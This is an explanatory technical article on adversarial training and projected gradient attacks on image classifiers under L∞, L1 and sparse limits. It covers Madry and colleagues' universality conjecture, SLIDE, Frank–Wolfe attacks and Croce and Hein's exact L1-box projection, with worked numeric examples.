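# Projected gradient attacks and adversarial training under L1, sparse and discrete perturbations

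## Adversarial training and the claim that one gradient attack stands for all

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will often mislabel one after someone deliberately makes small changes to its pixels, even if a person can't see the difference. The changed picture is an adversarial example, and a procedure that looks for one is an attack. Adversarial training runs an attack against the network throughout training and trains the network to label the changed pictures correctly.

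The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient gives how fast the loss grows as each pixel changes. In 2017, researchers at MIT conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD would resist them all. This has held up fairly well for one common kind of change, a small shift in every pixel. For other kinds (a cap on the total change, a handful of altered pixels, swapped words), PGD can find changes far weaker than the worst ones, and networks trained against it have looked robust until someone tried a different attack.

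### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested in another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and E the average over the data. The threat set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep that loss low. A small inner maximum guarantees that no attack confined to S can succeed, because the loss is low for every change in S.

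Robust optimisation has used formulas like this one since Abraham Wald's work in 1939, and in the conference version of their paper Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) credit three papers from 2015 with bringing it to adversarial examples. Those papers mostly handled the inner maximum with a single step on a linear approximation of the loss. The MIT group used many steps and argued that this was enough.

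Whether gradient attacks are enough matters because nobody can ordinarily compute the inner maximum for a network of useful size. The loss has many separate peaks inside the threat set S. Training therefore replaces the maximum with the loss at whatever point the attack returns. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) writes out this substitution explicitly. The returned point lies in S, so its loss is a lower bound on the maximum.

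Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. If the attack fools the network on an image, the network is not robust there. If the attack fails, the image is counted as robust, even though the attack may have missed a harmful change. Running a second attack and keeping the worse outcome for each image can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it.

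A weak attack used in evaluation makes the network look more robust than it is. In training it can do more damage, because the network may learn to lower the loss at the points the attack finds and leave it high elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-sized step. The network then scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against seven steps of PGD. This is an example of false robustness, meaning high robust accuracy against one attack that collapses under a stronger attack within the same threat set.

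When the collapse comes suddenly, partway through a run that had been going well, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in a CIFAR-10 network. Within one epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. A three-step PGD test would have missed the failure, because accuracy against it rose to 86% as accuracy against the ten-step version collapsed. Even attacks that share the name PGD can therefore differ greatly in strength.

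### Four limits on one small image

A threat set needs a size limit and a way to measure size. For example, a grey image has four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.60, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.4 from the third. The four usual measures, called norms, each give this change a different size.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
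|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L0 | the number of changed entries or pixels | 2 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count unchanged, but everyone uses the name. The radius ε is the largest size the attacker may use. An L∞ radius of 0.1 lets each of the four pixels change by 0.1, for a total of 0.4. An L1 radius of 0.4 allows that same change, but also lets the attacker put the whole 0.4 on one pixel. In a colour image each pixel has three entries, one per colour channel, so anyone setting an L0 limit has to specify whether it counts entries or pixels.

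These differences grow with the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 entries. The common L∞ radius for it is 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight brightness levels out of 255. A change within that limit can have an L1 norm of up to about 96.

The changed picture must also be a valid image, so every value has to stay between 0 and 1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat set as the points of the box [0, 1]ᵈ that lie within ε of the original, where d is the number of entries in the image. In the small image, the third pixel is at 0.95, so it can rise by at most 0.05 whatever the radius. The shape of the threat set therefore depends on the image.

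### The PGD loop

PGD alternates two operations. It takes a step that raises the loss, then moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the threat set. Under an L∞ limit one round is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, the map from a point outside the threat set to the closest point inside it. The word "descent" is a leftover from minimisation, as the attack descends on the negative of the loss.

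MIT's *Lecture 11* uses a linear model to explain why the attack steps along the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. If the output is wᵀx, a change δ adds wᵀδ to it. With every entry of δ capped at ε, the output rises most when each entry moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Over thousands of entries, these small changes add up to a large one. This is the steepest ascent step for L∞, the step of a given length in that norm that most raises a linear approximation of the loss. For L2, the steepest ascent step points along the gradient. For L1, it changes only one entry, which is one reason PGD is inefficient in an L1 ball, as Tramèr and Boneh found.

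Suppose the four-pixel image is attacked with an L∞ radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.08, and the gradient's signs are +, −, + and −. The first step gives 0.28, 0.42, 1.03 and 0.52. The third value is outside the pixel range, so the projection reduces it to 1.00. A second step with the same signs would give 0.36, 0.34, 1.08 and 0.44. All four values are now outside their allowed ranges, and the projection returns 0.30, 0.40, 1.00 and 0.50, a corner of the threat set. The L∞ projection is this simple because it can treat each entry separately.

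For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues at MIT trained against attacks of seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3. Each attack began at a random point near the original image. A k-step attack adds k forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs, so they estimated that adversarial training takes k + 1 times as long.

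The weights then take an ordinary training step on the attacked images. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum. For a loss that is continuously differentiable in the weights, it implies that the gradient at the true inner maximiser, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, because common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD returns a local peak that need not be the highest. They address the second problem by considering a smaller region S′ of the threat set in which PGD's point is the maximum, so that the theorem applies to an attacker confined to S′. That's a reasonable defence of the method, but if PGD keeps to a poor region of the threat set, the theorem guarantees progress only in that region.

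### Gradient-free attacks and gradient masking

A first-order attack, such as PGD or FGSM, uses only the loss and its gradient. A gradient-free attack uses only the network's scores, or only its final decisions. One example is Square Attack, one of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's test suite, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The two kinds overlap somewhat because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can query scores can estimate a gradient from small differences between them.

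Gradients usually help an attack, but a network can have gradient masking, where the gradients of the loss do not lead to harmful changes that exist. The loss may be flat or jagged around the input, then rise sharply a little further away. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which made the problem widely known, used PGD for bounded attacks, with 100 to 10,000 iterations where needed.

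Rounding can cause gradient masking. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein show this on a network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Dividing all its output scores by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective, without changing any of the network's decisions. Without this rescaling, the network kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on cross-entropy and 40.22% against Croce and Hein's full suite of attacks.

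### The universality claim

The universality claim, that robustness to PGD yields robustness to all first-order attacks, grew out of an experiment with restarts. Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each image, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. This was true for both normally and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

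The runs reached different local maxima. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles near 90 degrees to one another. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has very many local maxima with roughly equal values.

The paper argues that if 100,000 starts find no maximum much higher than the rest, any such maximum must be hard to find by following gradients. An attacker who uses only gradients should therefore not do much better than PGD. Since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, protection against such attackers would be worth having. The paper compares this kind of security with that in cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with a realistic amount of computing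 power, even though an unlimited amount might break it.

Mądry and colleagues hedged this claim more carefully than many later users of PGD did. They called it a conjecture and wrote that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". They described first-order attacks as universal only "in some sense", for the current practice of deep learning. In the 2017 abstract, they wrote of a security guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", but by the 2018 version they had narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". Both versions kept other bold claims, including the prediction that a network robust to PGD would withstand a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches".

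It helps to take the claim apart, because evidence for one piece is often cited for another:

1. PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses.
2. No other first-order attack finds much higher losses than PGD does.
3. A network trained on PGD is therefore protected against the other first-order attacks too.

The restart experiment is strong evidence that runs from different starting points reach similar losses, though it covers only ten images and one norm. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because all hundred thousand runs use the same step rule and loss function. If that rule is badly suited to a threat set, the runs may all stall at similar losses well below the maximum, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the attack had succeeded.

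Even if PGD does as well as other attacks, training against it may not protect against them, because training changes the network. PGD might be close to optimal on the initial network and much worse on the trained one. The FGSM-trained network above is an extreme case of an attack becoming less effective on the network trained against it.

Even when losses are "similar", a small difference can be enough to change whether an image is misclassified. On the MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD from a single start left 93.2% accuracy. Using 20 restarts lowered accuracy to 90.4%, so restarts alone raised the error rate from 6.8% to 9.6%. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

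The "wide range" of attacks that the trained networks resisted included FGSM, PGD with various settings, PGD on a loss taken from Carlini and Wagner, and adversarial examples transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. It stayed at 64.2% or higher on the transferred examples. All of these attacks are closely related to PGD, and none was a gradient-free search. Mądry and colleagues also invited outsiders to attack both networks, and a year later they had about fifteen submissions for MNIST and none for CIFAR-10 that beat their own transfer attack. This is somewhat better evidence because the outsiders could use any method, but they had no access to the network.

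All the restarts and training used L∞ balls, which the paper says were its focus. It also reports PGD attacks on the same L∞-trained networks under an L2 limit, where the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at a radius of 4.5. That radius is large enough to turn 20 pixels of a digit from fully black to fully white, and the paper notes that changes of this size could confuse a person.

This result rested on PGD alone, and gradient-free attacks later found the network much more brittle under L2 changes than PGD had suggested. Its first layer had learned thresholding filters, which ignore small changes to dark pixels and so leave PGD little gradient to follow. Tramèr and Boneh showed that MNIST networks trained against L∞ attacks learn to mask their gradients from attacks in other norms. The first problem with the claim therefore appeared in a result from the paper that proposed it,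 where the attack went outside the threat set used to study the claim.

### How small the gap is under L∞

Within that threat set, the claim has held up much better. Croce and Hein tested the MIT group's released CIFAR-10 network at the usual radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, their suite of four attacks, lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. That three-point gap is small, given that the suite combines two improved versions of PGD, a different kind of gradient attack and the gradient-free Square Attack, and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

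Most of that drop came from a better version of PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps its step size fixed, and its loss tends to level off after a few iterations, even if it runs for many more. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the radius, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. Using the same cross-entropy loss, it reduced accuracy to 44.75%, less than a point above the result for the whole suite. Square Attack alone left accuracy at 53.10%, so it was much weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected if the model isn't masking its gradients.

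The number has also held up under later scrutiny. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tracks the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each network, still listed 44.04% for it in April 2026, when the best network there reached 73.71%. These accuracies are upper bounds, and a further attack can lower them. One network's fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% after someone added examples transferred from a related network. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also argues for attacks built with full knowledge of the particular network, since standard gradient attacks can fail and gradient-free ones can be weak against randomised ensembles.

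The small gap also appears in more recent work. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with plain PGD as their baseline. Its accuracy was 49.12% against 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% against 100 steps and 44.28% against AutoAttack.

These networks were trained on PGD in the standard way, and the result does not extend to every defence. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. The loss often mattered more than the step size. Averaged over the L∞ networks, robust accuracy under the best fixed-step PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, while under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy it was 54.00%. All three are first-order attacks, so the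 second part of the claim fails even under L∞ if it is meant to cover any network and any loss function.

MNIST is again an exception. On the MIT group's MNIST network, at the L∞ radius it was trained for, accuracy was 90.57% under Auto-PGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. The gap is only two points, but Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, still found harmful changes that Auto-PGD had missed.

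## The direction of the gradient step in an L1 ball

A steepest-ascent step in PGD changes every value in the image under an L∞ limit, but only one value under an L1 limit. An L1 attack of a few dozen steps therefore leaves nearly all of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged, and the few values it changes soon reach 0 or 1 and can't go further. The attacks that replaced this version of PGD still follow the gradient, but they spread each step over more values.

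### Steepest steps in three norms

A small step v changes the loss by about g·v, where g is the gradient and g·v is the sum of gᵢvᵢ over all entries. The steepest ascent step of length α maximizes this sum.

Under L∞, the best step is the sign step, which moves every entry by α. Under L2, g·v is at most ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only when v points along g. The best step is therefore the gradient rescaled to length α.

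Under L1, all entries draw on one budget. Each unit of change in entry i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so any unit spent elsewhere than on the largest gradient entry earns less than it could have. In symbols,

g·v ≤ Σ |gᵢ||vᵢ| ≤ max|gᵢ| · Σ |vᵢ| ≤ α · max|gᵢ|

and the step reaches this bound by putting all of α on the entry with the largest gradient. If several entries tie for the largest, any split among them does equally well.

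For a gradient of (5, 4, 4, 4, 1) and a step of length 1, ignoring the pixel range, the three rules give these steps:

| Norm | Steepest step | On this gradient | Gain in the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | α · sign(g) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 18 |
| L2 | α · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.58, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.12) | 8.6 |
| L1 | α · sign(gⱼ) on the largest entry j, 0 elsewhere | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |

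*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives the same formulas and notes that attackers usually measure the step in the norm that defines the threat set. This is a convention, since an attacker confined to an L1 ball may take any step if it then projects the result back into the ball.

With the conventional step, 20 rounds starting from the original image change at most 20 of its 3,072 values, or about 0.7%. The projection doesn't change any others, because projecting onto an L1 ball only shrinks existing changes. Each round uses only one of the 3,072 gradient entries, though it needs a full forward and backward pass to compute them.

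Changing twenty values may not use up the budget. A common L1 radius for CIFAR-10 is 12, and a mid-grey value can change by only 0.5 before it reaches black or white, so twenty such values can change by at most 10 in total.

### A step that runs into the pixel range

Suppose an image has five pixels, all at 0.5, with the gradient above, an L1 radius of 2 and a linear loss. If pixel values were unbounded, the best change would add 2 to the first pixel and raise the loss by 10. But pixel values can't exceed 1.0, so the first pixel can increase by only 0.5. This raises the loss by 2.5 and leaves three quarters of the L1 budget unused.

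The best allowed change raises each of the first four pixels by 0.5. It uses the whole budget of 2 and gains 0.5 × (5 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 8.5, more than three times as much.

Running the attack longer doesn't fix this by itself. The first pixel still has the largest gradient, so every further step pushes it out of range and the projection puts it back. Maini and colleagues describe this loop, and their attack avoids it by choosing only among values that can still move. With that rule and steps of 0.5, the one-entry attack would reach the best change here in four rounds. On a real image, it would still need a new gradient for every value it changed.

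Nothing similar happens under L∞, which limits each entry separately, so clipping one entry doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Clipping also matters less under L∞ because a radius of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range, while an L1 radius of 12 is twelve times that range.

### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh kept the PGD loop and replaced the one-entry step. Their attack, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), starts with a change r of zero and repeats five operations:

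1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
2. Ignore every entry that already sits at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the pixel range.
3. Find the q-th percentile of the absolute gradient values. Set eᵢ to the sign of gᵢ where |gᵢ| reaches that percentile, and to 0 elsewhere.
4. Add γ · e / ‖e‖₁ to r, where γ is the step size.
5. Project r onto the L1 ball.

The percentile q sets how many entries move. At q = 99%, about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image pass the threshold. Dividing by ‖e‖₁, the number of selected entries, gives the step an L1 length of γ and moves each selected entry by the same amount. With a step size of γ = 3.06 in a ball of radius 12, each of the 31 entries moves by about 0.1 per step, so an entry can usually take several steps before it reaches its minimum or maximum value.

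The projection uses a 2008 algorithm by Duchi and colleagues. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. Entries that SLIDE changed only slightly early in the run can therefore return to their original values. The projection does not keep pixels within their valid range, and clipping them afterwards leaves some of the L1 budget unused.

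In the five-pixel example, a threshold of 5 selects only the first pixel and gains 2.5, as before. A threshold of 4 selects four pixels, moves each by 0.5 and gains 8.5, the best possible. A threshold of 1 selects all five, moves each by 0.4 and gains 7.2. An overly dense step wastes budget on pixels with small gradients, though here it wastes much less than the one-pixel step does.

If neither step pushes a pixel out of its valid range, a SLIDE step increases the linear approximation of the loss less than a one-entry step of the same L1 length, because its gain is proportional to the average magnitude of the selected gradient entries instead of the largest. SLIDE still updates several entries at once to make more progress with each gradient computation.

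Tramèr and Boneh tested this trade-off on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, running each attack for up to 1,000 steps and tracking the loss. They compared SLIDE at different percentiles with PGD using the one-entry step and with an earlier L1 attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method. At suitable percentiles, SLIDE reached much higher losses than either.

SLIDE also roughly matched EAD, a slower optimisation attack from 2018. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, with a radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8), each attack reduced accuracy to 66.6%. On a network trained against L∞ attacks, EAD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 17.6%, compared with 19.4% for SLIDE.

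SLIDE and the one-entry attack both use only the loss and its gradient. If "PGD" means taking the steepest step in the norm of the threat set, then SLIDE, another first-order attack, beats it by a wide margin, and that part of the universality claim fails under L1. SLIDE can fairly be called a form of PGD with a better step, which would answer this objection, but then "robust to PGD" means little under an L1 limit unless the step is specified.

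### The Frank–Wolfe attack and its step sizes

A Frank–Wolfe attack needs no projection. In each round, it finds the point in the threat set that maximizes the linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way there in a straight line. The L1 ball and the pixel range are both convex, so every point along the way is also in the threat set.

In a plain L1 ball, the Frank–Wolfe target point puts the entire radius on one entry. Tramèr and Boneh's comparison used an attack from Kang, Sun and colleagues' *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which chose Frank–Wolfe to avoid projecting onto an L1 ball truncated by the pixel range. This attack instead sorts the entries by gradient size and moves the top ones to 0 or 1 until the L1 radius is used up. In the five-pixel example, it finds the 8.5 change in its first round.

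So this attack already took the pixel range into account when choosing its target, and it still performed worse than SLIDE. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to its step sizes. In round t the attack moves a fraction 1/t of the way to its target, which is all the way in round 1, halfway in round 2, and 1% of the way in round 100. After 100 rounds, it would need another 100 to halve the old position's weight in the average.

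Such a schedule suits convex problems, where an early mistake doesn't trap the method. A network's loss has many local maxima within the threat set, and Tramèr and Boneh think that putting so much weight on the first steps makes a poor local optimum more likely. They report no runs with a different schedule, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the step size from that of the direction.

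*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends moving a fraction c/(c + k) in round k, with c above 1. The schedule of Kang and colleagues is the case c = 1 when rounds are counted from zero. Raising c to 2 nearly doubles the later steps, but they still shrink in proportion to 1/k.

A comparison in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) seems to favour one-entry steps. It used a Frank–Wolfe attack whose target changes a single entry. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy, ten rounds of this attack at an L1 radius of 64/255 lowered accuracy to 92.08% and changed 2.8 values per image on average. Ten-step PGD changed about 2,957 values and left accuracy at 94.19%.

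But that radius is only 0.25, about 1/48 of the usual 12. A mid-grey pixel can absorb the whole budget, so the pixel range rarely limits the step, and the one-entry step is close to the best linear step. Spreading 0.25 over nearly 3,000 values changes each by less than 0.0001. These results show that a step can be far too dense at a tiny radius, which fits the five-pixel arithmetic. Korotkova and Katrutsa didn't compare one-entry steps with SLIDE at radius 12.

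That paper's figure of 92.08% accuracy for a vision transformer after ten Frank–Wolfe rounds also looks like a copying error, because the accuracies in that row are identical to the smaller network's at all four radii. Five rounds had lowered the transformer's accuracy from 97.28% to 97.21%.

### Drawing the number of entries at random

Maini and colleagues used a variant of SLIDE in which the number of changed entries varies from step to step. At each step, the attack draws an integer k between 5 and 20, picks the k entries with the largest gradients among those that can still move, and changes each by α/k, where α is the L1 length of the step. For training on CIFAR-10 they used 50 steps with α = 1 and a radius of 12, and for testing they used 100 steps. With α = 1, each chosen entry moves by 0.05 to 0.2, and the attack needs at least 12 steps to reach the edge of the ball from the original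 image.

In their experiments, varying k helped against gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh had also randomised the count, but only during training, after a fixed percentile had let the network overfit to the attack. They drew the percentile q between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, which selects about 15 to 614 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The two ranges barely overlap, and neither group derived its range from the shape of the threat set.

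### The steepest step under both limits

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, supplied such a derivation. The "box" is the pixel range, and they asked for the change that most raises the linear approximation while respecting the L1 limit and the pixel range together:

maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ

Each entry has a certain amount of room in the direction its gradient points. The room zᵢ is 1 − xᵢ if the gradient is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. Their Proposition 2.2 gives the solution:

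1. Sort the entries by |gᵢ|, from largest to smallest.
2. Move each in turn by its full room zᵢ.
3. When the remaining budget is less than the next entry's room, give that entry whatever is left, and leave all the others alone.

The proposition as printed reverses the sorting order, but its proof uses the correct one. The solution is optimal because a unit of change uses the same amount of the L1 budget in every entry but raises the total more where the gradient is larger. If an entry with a large gradient could still change further while one with a smaller gradient had been changed, shifting a little budget from the second to the first would raise the total.

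Kang and colleagues used this same fill inside their Frank–Wolfe attack. In the five-pixel example, it gives the change with a gain of 8.5. If the first pixel starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5, it can move by only 0.1. The fill then moves it by that amount, the next three pixels by 0.5 each and the last by 0.4, for a gain of 6.9. The best step now changes five pixels instead of four, even though the gradient and radius are the same.

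Proposition 2.3 gives the average number of entries that the fill changes, assuming that pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The room zᵢ is then uniform too, whichever way the gradient points, so this average is the expected number of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 needed for their sum to reach ε. It equals the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of the probability that k such numbers add up to less than ε. Croce and Hein also prove a simpler lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down. At radius 12, the bound is 18.5 and the exact average is about 24.67, slightly more than twice the radius.

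We can derive that number from the average room, which is 1/2. The sum of k rooms is then about k/2. The last one usually overshoots the budget, and by a standard result for sums of random draws, the average overshoot is E[z²]/(2E[z]) = 1/3. Setting k/2 = ε + 1/3 gives k = 2ε + 2/3, which is 24.67 at ε = 12.

Real images aren't uniform noise, so the number of entries needed varies. An image that is mid-grey throughout needs 24 at radius 12. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so each can move either almost nowhere or almost the full range, and a radius of 10 takes only about 10 pixels. At radius 12 the count can never fall below 12, because no entry can move by more than 1. A one-entry step is therefore never the steepest step of full length in the real threat set.

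Croce and Hein take this as at least a partial justification for the denser steps of SLIDE and of Maini and colleagues' attack, since 24.67 lies between the maximum of 20 in Maini and colleagues' attack and SLIDE's 31. But that figure is for a single step as long as the whole radius, and both attacks take much shorter steps. By the same calculation, the steepest step of length 3.06 from the original image changes about 7 entries on average, and one of length 1 changes about 2.7. Both attacks therefore change more entries than the steepest step of the same length would. The pixel range explains why changing one entry is too few. The other reason for dense steps is that gradients take a lot of computation, which limits how many an attack can use.

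The best number of entries to update in each step also depends on the network. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five fixed densities on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps at radius 12. The default of 1% of entries was strongest on eight networks, 3% on three, and 0.1% on one, which is known for heavy gradient masking. Results for three of the twelve show how much the choice matters. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so the lowest in each row marks the strongest attack.

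| Network trained against | 3 entries | 9 entries | 31 entries | 92 entries | 307 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| L2 attacks | 47.0 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 |
| L∞ attacks | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

The three networks on which 92 entries worked best were all trained on L1 attacks. An evaluator who tuned SLIDE on the L2-trained network and kept 31 entries would overstate the L1-trained network's accuracy by about two points. Tuning on the L1-trained network and keeping 92 would overstate the L2-trained network's accuracy by about thirteen points. Croce and Hein's own attack, l1-APGD, starts with much denser steps and makes them sparser as it runs, instead of using a fixed number of entries.

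## Projection onto the L1 ball within the pixel range, and the attack l1-APGD

The L1 attacks of 2019 and 2020 moved an image back into the threat set by projecting it onto the L1 ball, then clipping its pixel values to between 0 and 1. The result is always an allowed image, but often not the nearest one, and it tends to leave part of the L1 budget unused.

In 2021, Croce and Hein replaced the two stages with an exact projection and used it to build l1-APGD, an attack that also adapts its steps as it runs. With this attack, they found that several published networks were less robust to L1 changes than their developers had reported, two of them by more than 50 points.

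### Projecting and then clipping

Clipping to the pixel range after projection does no harm under an L∞ limit, which applies to each pixel separately. Under an L1 limit the pixels share a budget, so when one pixel reaches the edge of its range, the budget it can't use should go to the others. Clipping after the projection can't do this, because the projection has already shrunk the changes to the other pixels.

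Tramèr and Boneh, and also Maini and colleagues, used Duchi and colleagues' projection, which handles only the L1 ball, and clipping was the easy way to add the pixel range. Both attacks have rules against pushing pixels already at 0 or 1 any further, but a pixel at 0.8 can still exceed 1 on the next step.

Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, the L1 radius is 0.8, and a step would raise the pixels by 1.0 and 0.8. The first pixel can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum of 1. The L1 projection doesn't account for this limit. It subtracts 0.5 from each change, which reduces the total from 1.8 to 0.8 and leaves (0.5, 0.3). Clipping then reduces the first change to 0.2. The final change, (0.2, 0.3), has an L1 norm of only 0.5, although the radius allows 0.8.

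The exact projection gives (0.2, 0.6). The first pixel still becomes white, and the second changes by the rest of the L1 budget. The table compares the two results with the result of clipping before projecting. The last column assumes a linear loss with gradient (5, 4).

| Method | Change | Budget spent | Distance from the proposed point | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the L1 ball, then clip | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
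| Clip, then project onto the L1 ball | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.91 | 3.3 |
| Exact projection | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.82 | 3.4 |

Swapping the order would therefore have fixed most of the problem here. The swapped order always gives an allowed image, because shrinking a change that is already within the pixel range can't take it out of range. But it isn't a true projection either, because it takes budget from the first pixel unnecessarily. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) mention the same order as a workable substitute under an L2 limit in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*.

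The pixel range matters less under L2, where the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so no pixel can move by more than half its range. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) point out in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that Auto-PGD for norms other than L1 still clips to the pixel range after projecting.

### The exact projection

Let x be the original image and u the point that the step proposes. Let γᵢ be the room that entry i has in the direction of its proposed move, 1 − xᵢ upward or xᵢ downward. The exact projection moves entry i in that direction by

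wᵢ = max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

where λ is a single number for the whole image. If the proposed changes, each cut to its room, already fit within the L1 radius ε, then λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the value that makes the wᵢ add up to exactly ε.

The exact projection differs from the ordinary L1 projection only in the cap γᵢ inside the formula. Because λ is chosen with the cap in place, a pixel that reaches the limit of its range counts toward the L1 budget only by the amount it can actually change. In the example, λ is 0.5 for the ordinary projection but only 0.2 for the exact one.

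The gap between each entry's value before and after projection explains why the formula is right. The projection minimises the sum of the squared gaps. Moving an entry a little further from its original value towards its pre-projection value reduces that sum in proportion to the remaining gap, so the budget should go to the entry with the largest gap that can still move. At the minimum, all the entries that have moved from their original values and still have room share the same gap, λ. Entries at the edge of the pixel range may have larger gaps because they can't move further, and entries that haven't moved have gaps of at most λ. In the example, the gaps are 0.8 for the first pixel, which is stuck at white, and 0.2 for the second.

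Finding λ takes O(d log d) time, most of it spent sorting, which is the same order as for the L1 ball alone. As λ rises from zero, the total change decreases piecewise linearly, and its slope changes at no more than two values of λ per entry: |uᵢ − xᵢ| − γᵢ, where the entry leaves the edge of its range, and |uᵢ − xᵢ|, where its change reaches zero. Croce and Hein sort these 2d values (6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image), go through them until the total drops below ε, and solve a linear equation on that last interval. In their timings, 100 iterations on 1,000 images took about 27 seconds with l1-APGD and 25 with SLIDE, so the better projection adds little time compared with computing the gradients.

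Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010) had proposed an algorithm for this projection in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* before it was used in attacks. They designed it for sparse signal problems, and its running time grows only linearly with d, even in the worst case. Croce and Hein also credit the form of the solution to a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, which they found after their own paper had been reviewed.

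### How much budget clipping loses

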